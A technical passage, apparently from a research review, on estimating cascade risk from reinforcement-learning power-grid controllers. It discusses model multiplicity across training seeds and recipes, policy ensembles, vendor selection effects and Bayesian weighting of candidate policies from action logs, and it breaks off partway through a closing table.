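The type of network made a much larger difference. A graph neural network, which passes information along the grid's own connections, scored 78.5% in familiar states and 65.1% in unfamiliar ones. Two recipes that were about 2 points apart in the familiar test were about 30 points apart in the unfamiliar one. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently, lists such design decisions alongside the seed as sources of variation. Its definition of multiplicity is easy to apply to controllers. Two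 models must lie within a chosen tolerance of each other on every measure used to accept them, and must differ by more than a chosen amount on some other measure that matters. For a grid controller, the acceptance measure could be the score in normal operation, and the other measure could be the cascade probability p(π).

An analyst who knows the training recipe may be able to rule out some of the possible behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects it had never seen together. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The preferences also followed from the training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a goal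 from an early stage kept some influence after a later stage replaced it. A simple model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. But Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so their results can't show how much two agents trained with the same recipe would differ.

### One hundred taxi policies

Copies that score the same in an ordinary test may already differ slightly in ways the test is too short to detect. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) ruled this out by proving that their policies behaved identically, and only then changed the task. Their simulated taxi collects and delivers passengers on a small grid without running out of fuel. After each job, a new passenger appears at random at one of four places. The researchers computed an optimal policy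 for completing five jobs, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed.

The networks were compared by model checking, which analyses every possible course of events instead of a sample. A deterministic policy leaves randomness only in the environment, and the two together form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A tool called COOL-MC builds this chain from the initial state. It looks up the policy's action there, adds every state that could follow, and repeats the process until no new states appear. If two policies produce the same chain, they behave identically on the task wherever the passengers appear.

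The chain also gives the probability of success. Let $x_s$ be the probability of eventually completing all the jobs from state s, and P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′. Then

$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'} ,$$

with x equal to 1 once the jobs are complete and 0 in any state from which the taxi can no longer complete them. Solving these equations gives the probability at the initial state without the sampling error of a simulation.

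The 100 policies fell into ten groups with different behaviour. The largest contained 82 policies, which always completed five jobs. The other 18 sometimes or always failed. Gross and colleagues then tested five of those 82 policies on longer tasks. Their probabilities of completing every job were as follows.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
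| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An optimal policy completes even ten jobs with certainty, so the longer tasks were all possible. Yet at seven jobs, one of the five networks always succeeded and two always failed, although no test on the original five-job task could have distinguished them. They probably diverged because one of their ten inputs is the number of completed jobs. During a sixth job, this input has a value that never occurs in the five-job data while the taxi is still working, so each network has to extrapolate.

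The majority vote did much better than the five policies' average at seven jobs and slightly worse at eight, where it always failed even though policy 2 alone sometimes succeeded. Voting creates a sixth policy that follows its own path, along which its members' mistakes can cancel or combine. For someone who installs one of the five at random, the vote's success rate would overstate the chance of completing seven jobs by 0.577 and put the small chance of completing eight at zero. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports, with theory and experiments, the idea that combining trained copies helps in unfamiliar settings.

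Gross and colleagues also modeled a taxi that could take any action that at least one of the five policies would choose. Using model checking, they found that this taxi could complete ten jobs with certainty, although each policy, acting alone, always failed at nine. The policies made their mistakes in different places, so at least one of them chose a correct action at every step of the successful route.

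The experiment demonstrates the effect clearly, but in a narrow setting. The full taxi model has 72,064 states, whereas a power grid with 20 lines has more than a million combinations of open and closed lines, even without counting changes in load. Gross and colleagues tested only one kind of change, a longer task. They also required the five policies to differ in which inputs most influenced their choices, so the five are not a random sample of the 82, and the average of 0.423 may not hold for the rest.

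All 100 policies learned by imitation from one data set, whereas copies trained by reinforcement learning also differ in their experience. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot arms trained in simulation to insert a peg in a hole. Some seeds produced policies that dropped the peg above the hole and grasped it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but depended on precise timing and was prone to fail on a real robot. The researchers found that success in simulation with random noise added to the actions was a good predictor of success on the hardware. Unlike the taxi policies, these policies already behaved differently in the training environment, so someone watching closely could have noticed the risk.

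### How feedback enlarges a small difference

A controller's action helps determine the next state, so if two controllers act differently once, further differences can follow, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

Take two policies that start in the same state. Let ε be the largest gap that can open in one step when the two choose from the same state, and let λ be the largest factor by which one step under the second policy can multiply an existing gap. The gap $d_t$ after t steps then satisfies $d_{t+1}\le\lambda d_t+\varepsilon$, and adding up T steps gives

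$$d_T\le\varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^{T}-1}{\lambda-1}\qquad(\lambda\neq 1).$$

If λ is 0.8, the gap never exceeds 5ε. If λ is 1.5, it can reach about 113ε in ten steps.

The factor λ depends on the policy as well as the system. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that an imitating policy's errors can grow exponentially with time even when the system it controls is stable, because the loop between the system and the imperfect policy can be unstable. An ordinary test on recorded data would miss this because it measures the policy's errors only in states the expert visited. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes those errors from the errors along the path the learned policy itself follows, which can be exponentially larger.

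Diverging paths don't always lead to different outcomes. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that, in simulated walking and running, two starting states only 0.0001 apart led to widely different movements under the same policy, but the movements stayed within a region of high reward. For a cascade estimate, a difference between two controllers matters only if it changes whether the failure spreads.

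On a power grid, even the first difference between two controllers' actions can be large, because a line is either open or closed. The networks that de Jong and colleagues trained matched the expert in 94–95% of test states when every substation had its usual layout, but in only 55–64% when a substation had been split in two. The controller can split substations itself, so its actions can lead to states where its next choice is less reliable.

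The fully connected network matched the expert 94.5% of the time in the usual layout and 61.3% of the time when a substation was split. If matches were independent, it would match the expert on three decisions in a row about 84% of the time in the usual layout, but about 36% of the time if the first action split a substation. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the split itself, because controllers split substations when the grid is already under strain.

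Many mismatches are also harmless, since several actions may work equally well. When one of the unfamiliar lines went out at random times, the same networks kept the grid running through about 84% of test days, compared with 54% for a controller that never acted. But De Jong and colleagues observed that a network acting without any check occasionally failed because of a single wrong action.

### The first minutes after a line loss

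Suppose two copies of a grid controller have taken the same actions throughout a year of normal operation. A storm then takes out one line and leaves a neighbouring line at 104% of its rating. One copy relieves the overload by changing the connections inside a substation, and the other opens line 7. Their grids were in the same state until then, but the second copy's grid is now missing two lines instead of one. When the copies have to act again five minutes later, the second is probably further from anything in its training data, and its next action is harder to predict from its past behaviour.

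Zhou and colleagues give the time between rounds of a cascade as 10 to 20 minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes would make two to four decisions in that time, enough to correct a mistake or add another. Some mistakes can't be corrected, however. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) cites a finding that, in one simulated grid, disconnecting a particular line always starts a cascade within three time steps.

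Software around the policy can block some of these actions. De Jong and colleagues simulated each proposed action first and did nothing if the action would overload a line. With this check, the fully connected networks completed about 88% of the days with unfamiliar outages, compared with 84% without it. The simulation covered only the immediate effect, so the check could still allow an action that caused trouble several steps later.

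Normal operation provides little evidence about how a controller will act in an emergency. If the sound and faulty policies in the earlier invented example both do nothing on quiet days, the average cascade probability stays at 3.9% no matter how many quiet years follow. The taxi experiment is the extreme case, because even a proof covering every possible five-job run gave no way to identify the policy that would always complete seven jobs.

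Ordinary tests are still worth running, since they would have exposed the 18 taxi policies that failed at five jobs. But they cannot by themselves narrow the range of emergency behavior under q(π), which the cascade estimate depends on. To narrow that range, an analyst has to test the controller after line losses, including in the states that its own switching then creates.

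## How is a policy ensemble built, and what does each source of variation represent?

An analyst who lacks the deployed weights has to produce plausible controllers and test how they respond to line losses. The resulting cascade estimate covers only the unknowns that the analyst varied between controllers. For example, ten policies that differ only in their training seeds don't show how the controller would behave if the vendor had used a different reward.

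### The steps

No cascade study appears to set out a procedure for building a policy ensemble, but common practice in machine learning supplies most of the steps. The analyst first lists which parts of the training recipe the vendor has disclosed. If only the reward is undisclosed, the analyst keeps the disclosed parts fixed, chooses several plausible rewards, and trains several policies with each reward, each with a different seed. The runs should share only what the vendor's own runs would share, such as a public pretrained network. The analyst then runs each policy through the acceptance tests that the utility would require before installation, keeps the policies that pass, records how many failed under each reward, and gives each remaining policy a weight.

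The rejected runs can affect the weights of the remaining policies. Suppose two rewards seem equally plausible, and nine of ten runs pass with the first but only three of ten with the second. If the vendor trained one controller and it passed, the first reward becomes three times as likely as the second, and all twelve remaining policies get the same weight, 1/12. But if the vendor kept retraining until a controller passed, the two rewards stay equally likely, because either would eventually have produced a passing controller. Each of the nine policies then gets 1/18, and each of the three gets 1/6.

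### What to vary

| What varies | What the analyst does not know | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The random choices in the vendor's run | The whole recipe |
| Resampled data | Which records the vendor happened to collect | The process that produced the records |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate | Algorithm, data and reward |
| Reward | What the vendor trained the controller to achieve | Algorithm and simulator |
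| Training simulator | The model of the grid used in training | Algorithm and reward |
| Algorithm | The learning method or type of network | The task |
| Newer data | What the next version will learn from | The recipe, unless the vendor revises it |

The training recipe determines what a seed changes. In Cowling's robot-arm experiments, the seed also set the initial weights, except in pretrained policies such as SmolVLA. Whether it sets them may not matter much. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained thousands of image classifiers while varying the initial weights, the order of the data and the random alterations to the images, separately or together. In long training runs, varying the initial weights alone produced as much spread in accuracy as varying all three. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 made two networks disagree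 on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect. So even if a vendor reveals its seed, an analyst who retrains on different hardware may get another policy from the same recipe instead of a copy of the deployed one.

Resampling the data covers less uncertainty than it appears to when the records have a common origin. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained 15 policies to handle laboratory glassware, each with its own seed and a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations. But software had generated all 4,000 from ten human demonstrations, so the ensemble doesn't capture the effect of starting from a different ten. Grid records have a similar problem. Successive minutes of one storm contain much the same information, so an analyst should resample whole storms. Training on a quarter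 of the data may also produce weaker policies than the vendor's. If the vendor has disclosed its data set, resampling adds variation that the real controller doesn't have.

Hyperparameters can change the spread between seeds as well as the average. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance in underlying accuracy rose fivefold. The spread measured at one setting therefore may not hold at another.

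Changing the reward can alter decisions in a way that changing the seed would not. Suppose the reward subtracts 2 points for opening a line. If it subtracts 100 points for a blackout, opening the line is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a blackout by more than 2 percentage points. If it subtracts only 20 points for a blackout, opening the line has to lower the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Two well-trained controllers with these rewards will act differently whenever the reduction is between 2 and 10 percentage points, whichever seeds they were trained with.

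For the training simulator, the analyst needs to know whether the vendor used domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training so that one policy learns to cope with many conditions. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes differences between simulation and reality as inevitable, and finds that too much randomisation limits performance by making the policy conservative. Training with line ratings that vary from 90% to 110% of nominal produces one policy. Training separate policies at 90%, 100% and 110% represents the case where the vendor used a single value the analyst doesn't know. If the vendor did randomise, every policy in the ensemble should be trained with randomisation, over a range that the analyst varies between policies. All of the policies are then run in the same cascade simulator, whichever simulator they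 were trained in.

The algorithm and network type can matter more than the seed, as network type did in de Jong and colleagues' 14-bus experiments.

If a vendor retrains its controller every year, a five-year risk estimate covers a sequence of policies, so the analyst should sample whole sequences. Successive versions are probably more alike if each update starts from the current weights than if the vendor trains from scratch.

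A controller that behaved well before an update may not behave well after it. With 200 demonstrations instead of 100, one of Cowling's two Diffusion Policy seeds scored 3 out of 10 instead of 6, and the other scored 7 instead of 0, although each seed began from the same initial weights both times. The 7 fell to 2 on re-testing, so noise could explain the reversal. The controller in service also affects what its successor learns. If it always relieves line 7 at 90% of the line's rating, the new records contain no examples of line 7 at 98%. There seems to be little published evidence on how much retraining or a change of reward alters a controller's behaviour in emergencies.

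### Several seeds within each recipe

If each recipe has only one seed, the analyst can't tell whether two policies differ because of the recipe or by chance. A nested design, with several seeds for every recipe, separates the two. Let there be R recipes with S seeds each. For recipe r, let $\bar p_r$ be the average cascade probability and $s_r^2$ the variance between its seeds, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all recipes. The contributions of seeds, W, and of recipes, B, are then

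$$W=\frac{1}{R}\sum_r s_r^2,\qquad B=\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_r(\bar p_r-\bar p)^2-\frac{W}{S}.$$

The formula for B subtracts W/S because averages over a few seeds would differ somewhat even if all the recipes were equivalent. Together, W and B estimate the between-policy variance, which is the variance of p(π) across the policy distribution. This version of the estimate gives the recipes equal weight and treats them as a sample of those the vendor might have used.

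Suppose, with invented numbers, that four seeds give cascade probabilities of 1, 1, 2 and 4% under one reward, 3, 3, 4 and 6% under a second, and 8, 8, 9 and 11% under a third. The variance between seeds is 2 in each case, so W = 2. The averages are 2, 4 and 9%, with a variance of 13, so B = 13 − 2/4 = 12.5. The choice of reward accounts for about 86% of the total, and asking the vendor which reward it used would do far more to narrow the estimate than training extra seeds. (W also includes error from simulating a limited number of line losses, so each policy needs enough of them.)

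Testing only one training method can be misleading, as an experiment on a humanoid robot shows. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compares three training methods, with three seeds each, on soft ground and with extra weight on the robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation collapsed with every seed. Those trained with ERFI were erratic, and their performance varied by seed. Those trained with the paper's own method tracked the target speed steadily with every seed. An analyst who tried only domain randomisation and another who tried only the paper's method would each have found that the seeds agreed, but they would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the robot stays upright.

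With too few seeds, a study can get even the direction of a recipe's effect wrong. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tested rules for choosing a classifier's settings before its use on unfamiliar data. In 12 tasks, one rule chose different settings from ordinary validation, and the researchers compared the two choices across five seeds. In 10 of those tasks, the rule's choice did better than validation's with some seeds and worse with others.

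### Cheaper substitutes for separate runs

Training each policy separately takes a lot of computation, as the unfinished Greedy-RL runs of de Mol and colleagues showed. One way to save computation is to take several policies from a single run. *SEERL* (Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues, 2021) raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the policy, at the end of each cycle. Training five policies this way takes about as much computation as training one.

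These checkpoints differed in their action probabilities, but the KL divergence between independently trained policies was much larger. Saphal and colleagues regarded the larger divergence as a drawback because they wanted the policies to vote on each action, and the independent policies agreed too little for a vote to find a good one. For a risk analyst, the larger divergence is a reason to prefer independent runs, because the vendor's controller came from a separate run and may differ from the analyst's copy as much as two independent runs differ from each other. Greater divergence isn't always more realistic, though. Checkpoints from a run that the researchers disturbed with random values also diverged a lot, but a vendor would have no reason to train that way.

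Another way to save resources is to build one network with several outputs, called heads, that share most of its weights. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compared this and two other weight-sharing designs with fully separate networks. In the hardest tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn a route through a maze from recordings of other journeys. Separate networks did well on these tasks, while the weight-sharing designs failed with most hyperparameter choices. The weight-sharing designs were competitive on easier tasks. This evidence is indirect for policy ensembles, because the networks estimated the values of actions to train a single policy. The comparison shows how well each design supported learning, but not how widely a set of policies would differ.

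Networks with separate weights can still influence one another, because many algorithms train every value network towards a target computed from all of their estimates. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 toy problems to test a shared target meant to make the estimates cautious. In 221 of them, the target made some estimates optimistic instead.

Dropout, which neither study tested, switches off random units in a network. Developers normally use it only in training, but an analyst can leave it on afterwards to turn one trained network into many. Each variant must keep the same units off for a whole simulated episode. If the analyst picks new units at every decision, the result is a single stochastic policy, and the analyst ends up treating uncertainty about the controller as randomness in its behaviour. Because all the variants come from one training run, they may miss behaviour that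 another run would produce.

The spread of a single policy's action probabilities is a poor substitute for an ensemble. It covers only aleatory variability, as Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, and such policies are often overconfident when conditions change. A sensible compromise is to train a few independent policies and check how much they differ in the minutes after a line loss. If a method that needs less computation gives a similar spread in those states, the analyst can use it to enlarge the ensemble.

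### Which run does the vendor install?

Developers often train several policies and install the one that scores best in validation, a test used to choose between candidates, so the deployed policy is not a random draw from all the runs. Suppose 10% of runs produce the faulty policy from the earlier invented example, with a 30% chance of a cascade after a line loss, and the vendor chooses the best of ten. If faulty policies always score worse than sound ones, the vendor almost never installs one, and the average cascade probability is about 1%. If both kinds score alike, selection makes no difference and the average stays at 3.9%. But the faulty policy might score higher, perhaps because its frequent switching saves money on normal days. The vendor then installs a faulty policy whenever at least one of the ten runs produces one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the average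 rises to about 20%.

An analyst who knows the vendor's selection rule can build it into the weights. If the analyst ranks n trained policies by validation score, the chance that the policy in place r would be the best of k drawn at random is

$$w_r=\binom{n-r}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If there are 20 policies and the vendor picks the best of five, the top policy gets a weight of 0.25, the second about 0.20, and the bottom four zero.

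Real selection rules can be more complicated than taking the highest average. In *Learning Selective Merge Policies for Deadline-Constrained Coded Caching via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers chose a data-caching controller from four candidates using each one's average advantage over a baseline minus half its standard deviation, measured on 50 validation seeds. They then tested the winner on 50 other seeds. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes how robot policies are chosen for deployment as largely ad hoc. When the choice is ad hoc, an analyst has to spread probability over several rules.

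Selection also happens within a training run. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that performance can fluctuate so much during training that the last policy is considerably worse than the best one. The recipe therefore includes whether the vendor keeps the last checkpoint or the best.

### What a better score says about emergencies

Early evidence from image classification suggests that a seed that scores well may be little better than the others. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a network and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the copies that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. With 1,000 copies of a larger network, Jordan found real differences on unfamiliar images. The standard deviation of underlying accuracy was 0.257 points on sketches, compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs.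 But a copy's accuracy on the photographs explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on the sketches.

Reinforcement learning is often less stable than this, and when training is unstable, a run's good result in validation is more likely to carry over to the final test. Jordan also retrained two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each. The genuine spread in accuracy was about ten times larger for the bigger, less stable model, and its runs that did well in validation also tended to do well in the final test. Validation can therefore identify runs that failed to learn, which happens in reinforcement learning.

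Among runs that did learn, newer evidence from robots gives less reason to trust small differences in validation loss. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports validation errors for what appear to be the same four SmolVLA policies that Cowling trained on 200 demonstrations. Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%, although the policies differed widely in how often they started moving. The ACT policies' errors varied more, by 4 to 7%, even though the policies did not detectably differ on the robot. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) declined to choose robot policies by validation loss because only a test on the robot would show how well they worked.

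A test that more closely matches the conditions of use can do better. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* used a noise test to choose between seeds for its peg-inserting robot arms, because the test had predicted performance on the real robot well.

According to *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), validation remains useful when circumstances change as long as the test ranks policies in roughly the order they would have in use. The test can be much easier than a real emergency, provided that the policies that do better on the test also do better in the emergency. A higher score should therefore change an analyst's beliefs about emergencies if the test included line losses and the states that the controller's own switching creates, or if scores on the test have predicted emergency behaviour for similar controllers.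 A small lead on a test of ordinary weeks should barely change the weights.

### Averaging outcomes or averaging actions

Once the weights are set, the analyst runs each policy separately through whole episodes and averages the outcomes. Averaging the policies' actions at each step, or taking a vote, would misrepresent a grid that runs only one of them. If one policy would charge a battery at 10 megawatts and another would discharge it at 10, their average would leave the battery idle, which neither policy would do. On later steps, both policies would also be choosing actions in states that the combined controller had reached, so the mistakes each makes on its own would not accumulate.

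Some rules for combining the policies' actions remove the behaviour a risk analyst is looking for. One rule that Saphal and colleagues describe repeatedly discards the action furthest from the average until two remain, so a single faulty policy would rarely have influence. Majority votes can have the same effect, as happened with the taxi policies.

Picking one policy at random for each decision is also a mistake. If 10% of the policies are faulty, the real controller has a 10% chance of being faulty, however many decisions it makes. With a new draw for each decision, there is about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that a faulty policy makes at least one of three decisions, but only a 0.1% chance that faulty policies make all three.

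Sometimes the combined ensemble is the controller, as in the chemistry robot of Jones and colleagues. The robot carries out the average of its policies' actions, so averaging at every step is the correct way to simulate it. When the policies keep disagreeing strongly about at least three of the seven components of an action, a rule-based backup controller takes over.

Such a controller can perform very differently from its members. In the robot's hardest task, placing a vial in a rack, a single policy succeeded in 21.3% of simulated attempts. Without the backup, the average of five policies succeeded in 51.7%, the average of ten in 55.0% and the average of 15 in 42.0%. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging over more policies may have made the movements too small, so the robot ran out of time. The types of failure also changed. The single policy dropped the vial or tipped it too far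 in 62.3% of attempts, while such accidents made up less than half of the averaged policies' failures. With the backup switched on, the success rate for 15 policies rose to as much as 68.0%.

For a risk assessment, the 15 networks, the averaging and the backup together form one policy π, with one probability of failure p(π). The networks' disagreement affects what the robot does, but it doesn't measure how much a second robot built from the same recipe would differ. To measure that, an analyst would have to train several complete sets of 15 and run each set as a single controller.

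## What does a Bayesian posterior over policies add?

An analyst with several candidate policies can reweight them using a log of the real controller's actions. The weights before reading the log are the prior, and they could come from rerunning the vendor's training recipe. A candidate's likelihood is the probability that it would have taken the logged actions. To get the posterior, the analyst multiplies each candidate's prior weight by its likelihood, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

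### Updating from a log

For a log of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, Bayes' rule gives candidate $\pi_i$ the weight

$$q(\pi_i\mid \text{log})=\frac{q(\pi_i)\prod_t \pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j q(\pi_j)\prod_t \pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in twenty is dangerous, so its prior weight is 5%. The log contains ten alarm states. In each, the dangerous policy would have taken the recorded action with probability 0.6, and the others with probability 0.9. The likelihoods are 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.0060, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The dangerous policy's weight becomes

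$$\frac{0.05\times 0.0060}{0.05\times 0.0060+0.95\times 0.349}\approx 0.0009 ,$$

or about 0.09%. If line losses end in a cascade 30% of the time under the dangerous policy and 1% under the others, the average cascade probability falls from 2.45% to 1.03%.

Each alarm multiplies the odds on the dangerous policy by 0.6/0.9, so the result depends heavily on how differently the candidates behave. If the dangerous policy would have taken each recorded action with probability 0.85 instead of 0.6, its weight after ten alarms would still be 2.9%, and it would take about 71 alarms to reach 0.09%. If all the candidates give the same probability to every logged action, the weight stays at 5% however long the log is. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove more generally that the posterior equals the prior when the likelihood is equal for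 everything the prior allows.

Choosing informative states therefore helps more than lengthening the log. Suppose the vendor runs the deployed controller on one simulated double outage, in which the sound policies would do nothing with probability 0.95 and the dangerous one with probability 0.05. If the controller does nothing, that single result cuts the dangerous policy's weight from 5% to 0.28%.

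The product treats each alarm as an independent draw, which is right for a stochastic policy whose probabilities the analyst knows. It can be badly wrong if the policies are deterministic and the 0.6 and 0.9 express the analyst's uncertainty about what each kind of policy does. Ten alarms from one storm may then provide little more information than one alarm, and one alarm would lower the dangerous policy's weight only to 3.4%.

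### When no candidate is right

Game theorists have long studied this kind of updating for players who don't know how their opponents behave. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) applies it to an AI agent that has to work alongside others. Each hypothesised behaviour is treated as a black-box program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for every action. Since each program specifies a complete behaviour, the agent can also use it to predict actions in situations that haven't arisen. A cascade analyst needs such predictions too, because the log may contain no double outages. In that case, the predictions for a double outage come from how the candidate was built, and the log has tested them only indirectly.

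Albrecht and colleagues adapt a result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer that predictions of future behaviour approach the truth if the analyst's beliefs give some probability to every event that can really occur. A small set of deterministic networks will usually fail this condition. Suppose each of twenty candidates disagrees with the deployed controller in 5% of alarm states, independently. The chance that a given candidate matches 100 alarms in a row is 0.6%, so there is an 89% chance that all twenty conflict with a log of that length. Every candidate would then have zero likelihood, and Bayes' rule could not produce a posterior.

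An analyst can avoid this by allowing each candidate a small error rate, but the posterior then depends on that rate. With two possible actions, equal prior weights and an error rate of 2%, a candidate with three mismatches outweighs one with five by 2,401 to 1. With an error rate of 10%, the ratio is 81 to 1. Both ratios look decisive, although neither candidate is the real controller.

Posterior weights only compare candidates with each other, so one candidate's weight can reach 99% even when all of them are wrong. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a separate statistical test of whether a hypothesised behaviour could plausibly have produced the observed actions. They also show that the usual product of probabilities can lead to false beliefs, and they study alternatives for behaviour that changes during the interaction. If a vendor's software update replaced one deterministic policy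 with another halfway through a log, the product gives both policies zero probability, so the analyst should split the log at each update.

### A learner's posterior over the environment

Reinforcement-learning papers often use "posterior" for a learner's beliefs about its environment. For a policy π and an environment model m, the probability of a history of N actions is

$$\Pr(\text{history}\mid \pi,m)=\rho(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{N}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) ,$$

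where ρ gives the probability of the starting state and $P_m$ the probability of each next state. An outside analyst compares policies. The grid's response to each action is the same whichever policy chose it, so the $P_m$ factors cancel and the product of action probabilities remains. A learner already knows its own policy and compares environments, so the π factors cancel instead.

*Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) turns a posterior over environments into one over optimal policies. Its method, Likelihood-Free Iterated Batch Importance Sampling, is meant for environments that researchers can simulate but can't describe with a formula for $P_m$. It starts with thousands of guesses about the environment's parameters, called particles, and simulates 50 histories from each. Particles whose simulated histories resemble the real one get more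 weight. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends every simulated history by a step and updates the weights. It also tightens the required resemblance in stages, copying the heavier particles and shifting the copies slightly so that they differ. It then computes the optimal policy for each remaining particle, which gives a sample of policies.

Masini and colleagues tested this on a simulated clinical trial with two actions, treatment and placebo, and two outcomes, remission or none. The true remission rates were 0.8 with treatment and 0.3 with placebo, and treatment had a 70% chance of a side effect that reduced the reward by 0.2. Their definition of an optimal policy includes a bonus for randomness, so at the true rates the optimal policy assigns treatment to about 59% of patients. If the rates were 0.6 and 0.4, it would assign treatment to about 51.5%, so uncertainty about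 the remission rates makes the best policy uncertain too.

The trial is simple enough to have an exact posterior for comparison. When the algorithms were given how often each outcome followed each action among 48 patients, a basic method that keeps only the simulations closest to the real data produced a distribution of policies at a distance of 0.004 from the exact one, compared with about 0.03 for LF-IBIS. It also took 13 seconds instead of more than 20 minutes. LF-IBIS did better when the algorithms could compare only total rewards, with distances of 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the basic method. However, the trial has only two states and two actions, so it is far simpler than a power grid.

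Even on a grid, the result would be a distribution over the policies that might be best, and the vendor's controller may not be among them. To use it as q(π), an analyst would have to assume that the vendor had the same data and reward and found the exact optimum. The distribution also narrows as data about the environment accumulate. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024) note in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* that the epistemic part of the variance in returns goes to zero with unlimited data. Differences between training runs can persist, as they did for the taxi policies that diverged despite learning from the same complete record.

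The prior can overwhelm a small data set. Valdettaro and Faisal warn that if an action has many possible next states, a generic prior can put far too much probability on outcomes nobody has observed. With 1,000 possible next states and a prior equivalent to having seen each once, an outcome that occurs in all ten real observations has a posterior probability of only 11/1,010, or about 1.1%. For their largest problem, intensive-care treatment, they use a prior that favours a small number of outcomes.

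A posterior over environments can also lead to a single policy. Valdettaro and Faisal look for the policy with the best average value across the plausible environments. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, train a policy with a memory, so that it can adapt to what has happened. In their simplest example, the agent chooses between two options but has data on only one. Predictions from an ensemble of reward models varied about ten times as much for the option without data. The agent learned to try that option briefly and then keep whichever was better. On a grid, similar training might produce a controller that tests an unfamiliar switch during an emergency. An analyst should simulate such a controller as one policy with a memory.

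### A posterior over values

Other learners keep a posterior over Q(s, a), the return they expect from each action, mainly to decide where to explore. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, compute an upper bound u on its variance with a recursion:

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a') .$$

Here ν is the uncertainty from the current step, and $\bar P$ is the average probability of each next state under the learner's beliefs. The recursion adds variances, where many earlier methods added standard deviations. If ten successive rewards each have an independent uncertainty of variance 0.1, their total has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, but adding the ten standard deviations gives about 3.2. An agent using the larger figure wastes time exploring long routes whose returns it can already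 predict fairly well.

The agent adds random noise, scaled by the square root of u, to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. Replacing simple random exploration with this rule improved a standard algorithm on 51 of 57 Atari games. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) guides exploration with an ensemble, collecting data by running the policies whose values the ensemble members disagree about most.

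Uncertainty about values is a poor guide to uncertainty about actions. Suppose a learner estimates a return of 10 for doing nothing and 5 for opening line 7, each with an independent standard error of 1. The chance that opening line 7 is better is only about 0.02%. If the estimates are instead 10.0 and 9.9 with standard errors of 0.1, the values are much more certain, but that chance is about 24%, so retraining could easily reverse the choice.

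### Which distribution fits which analyst?

| What the analyst has | Suitable policy distribution q(π) |
|---|---|
| The deployed weights and code | The deployed policy alone |
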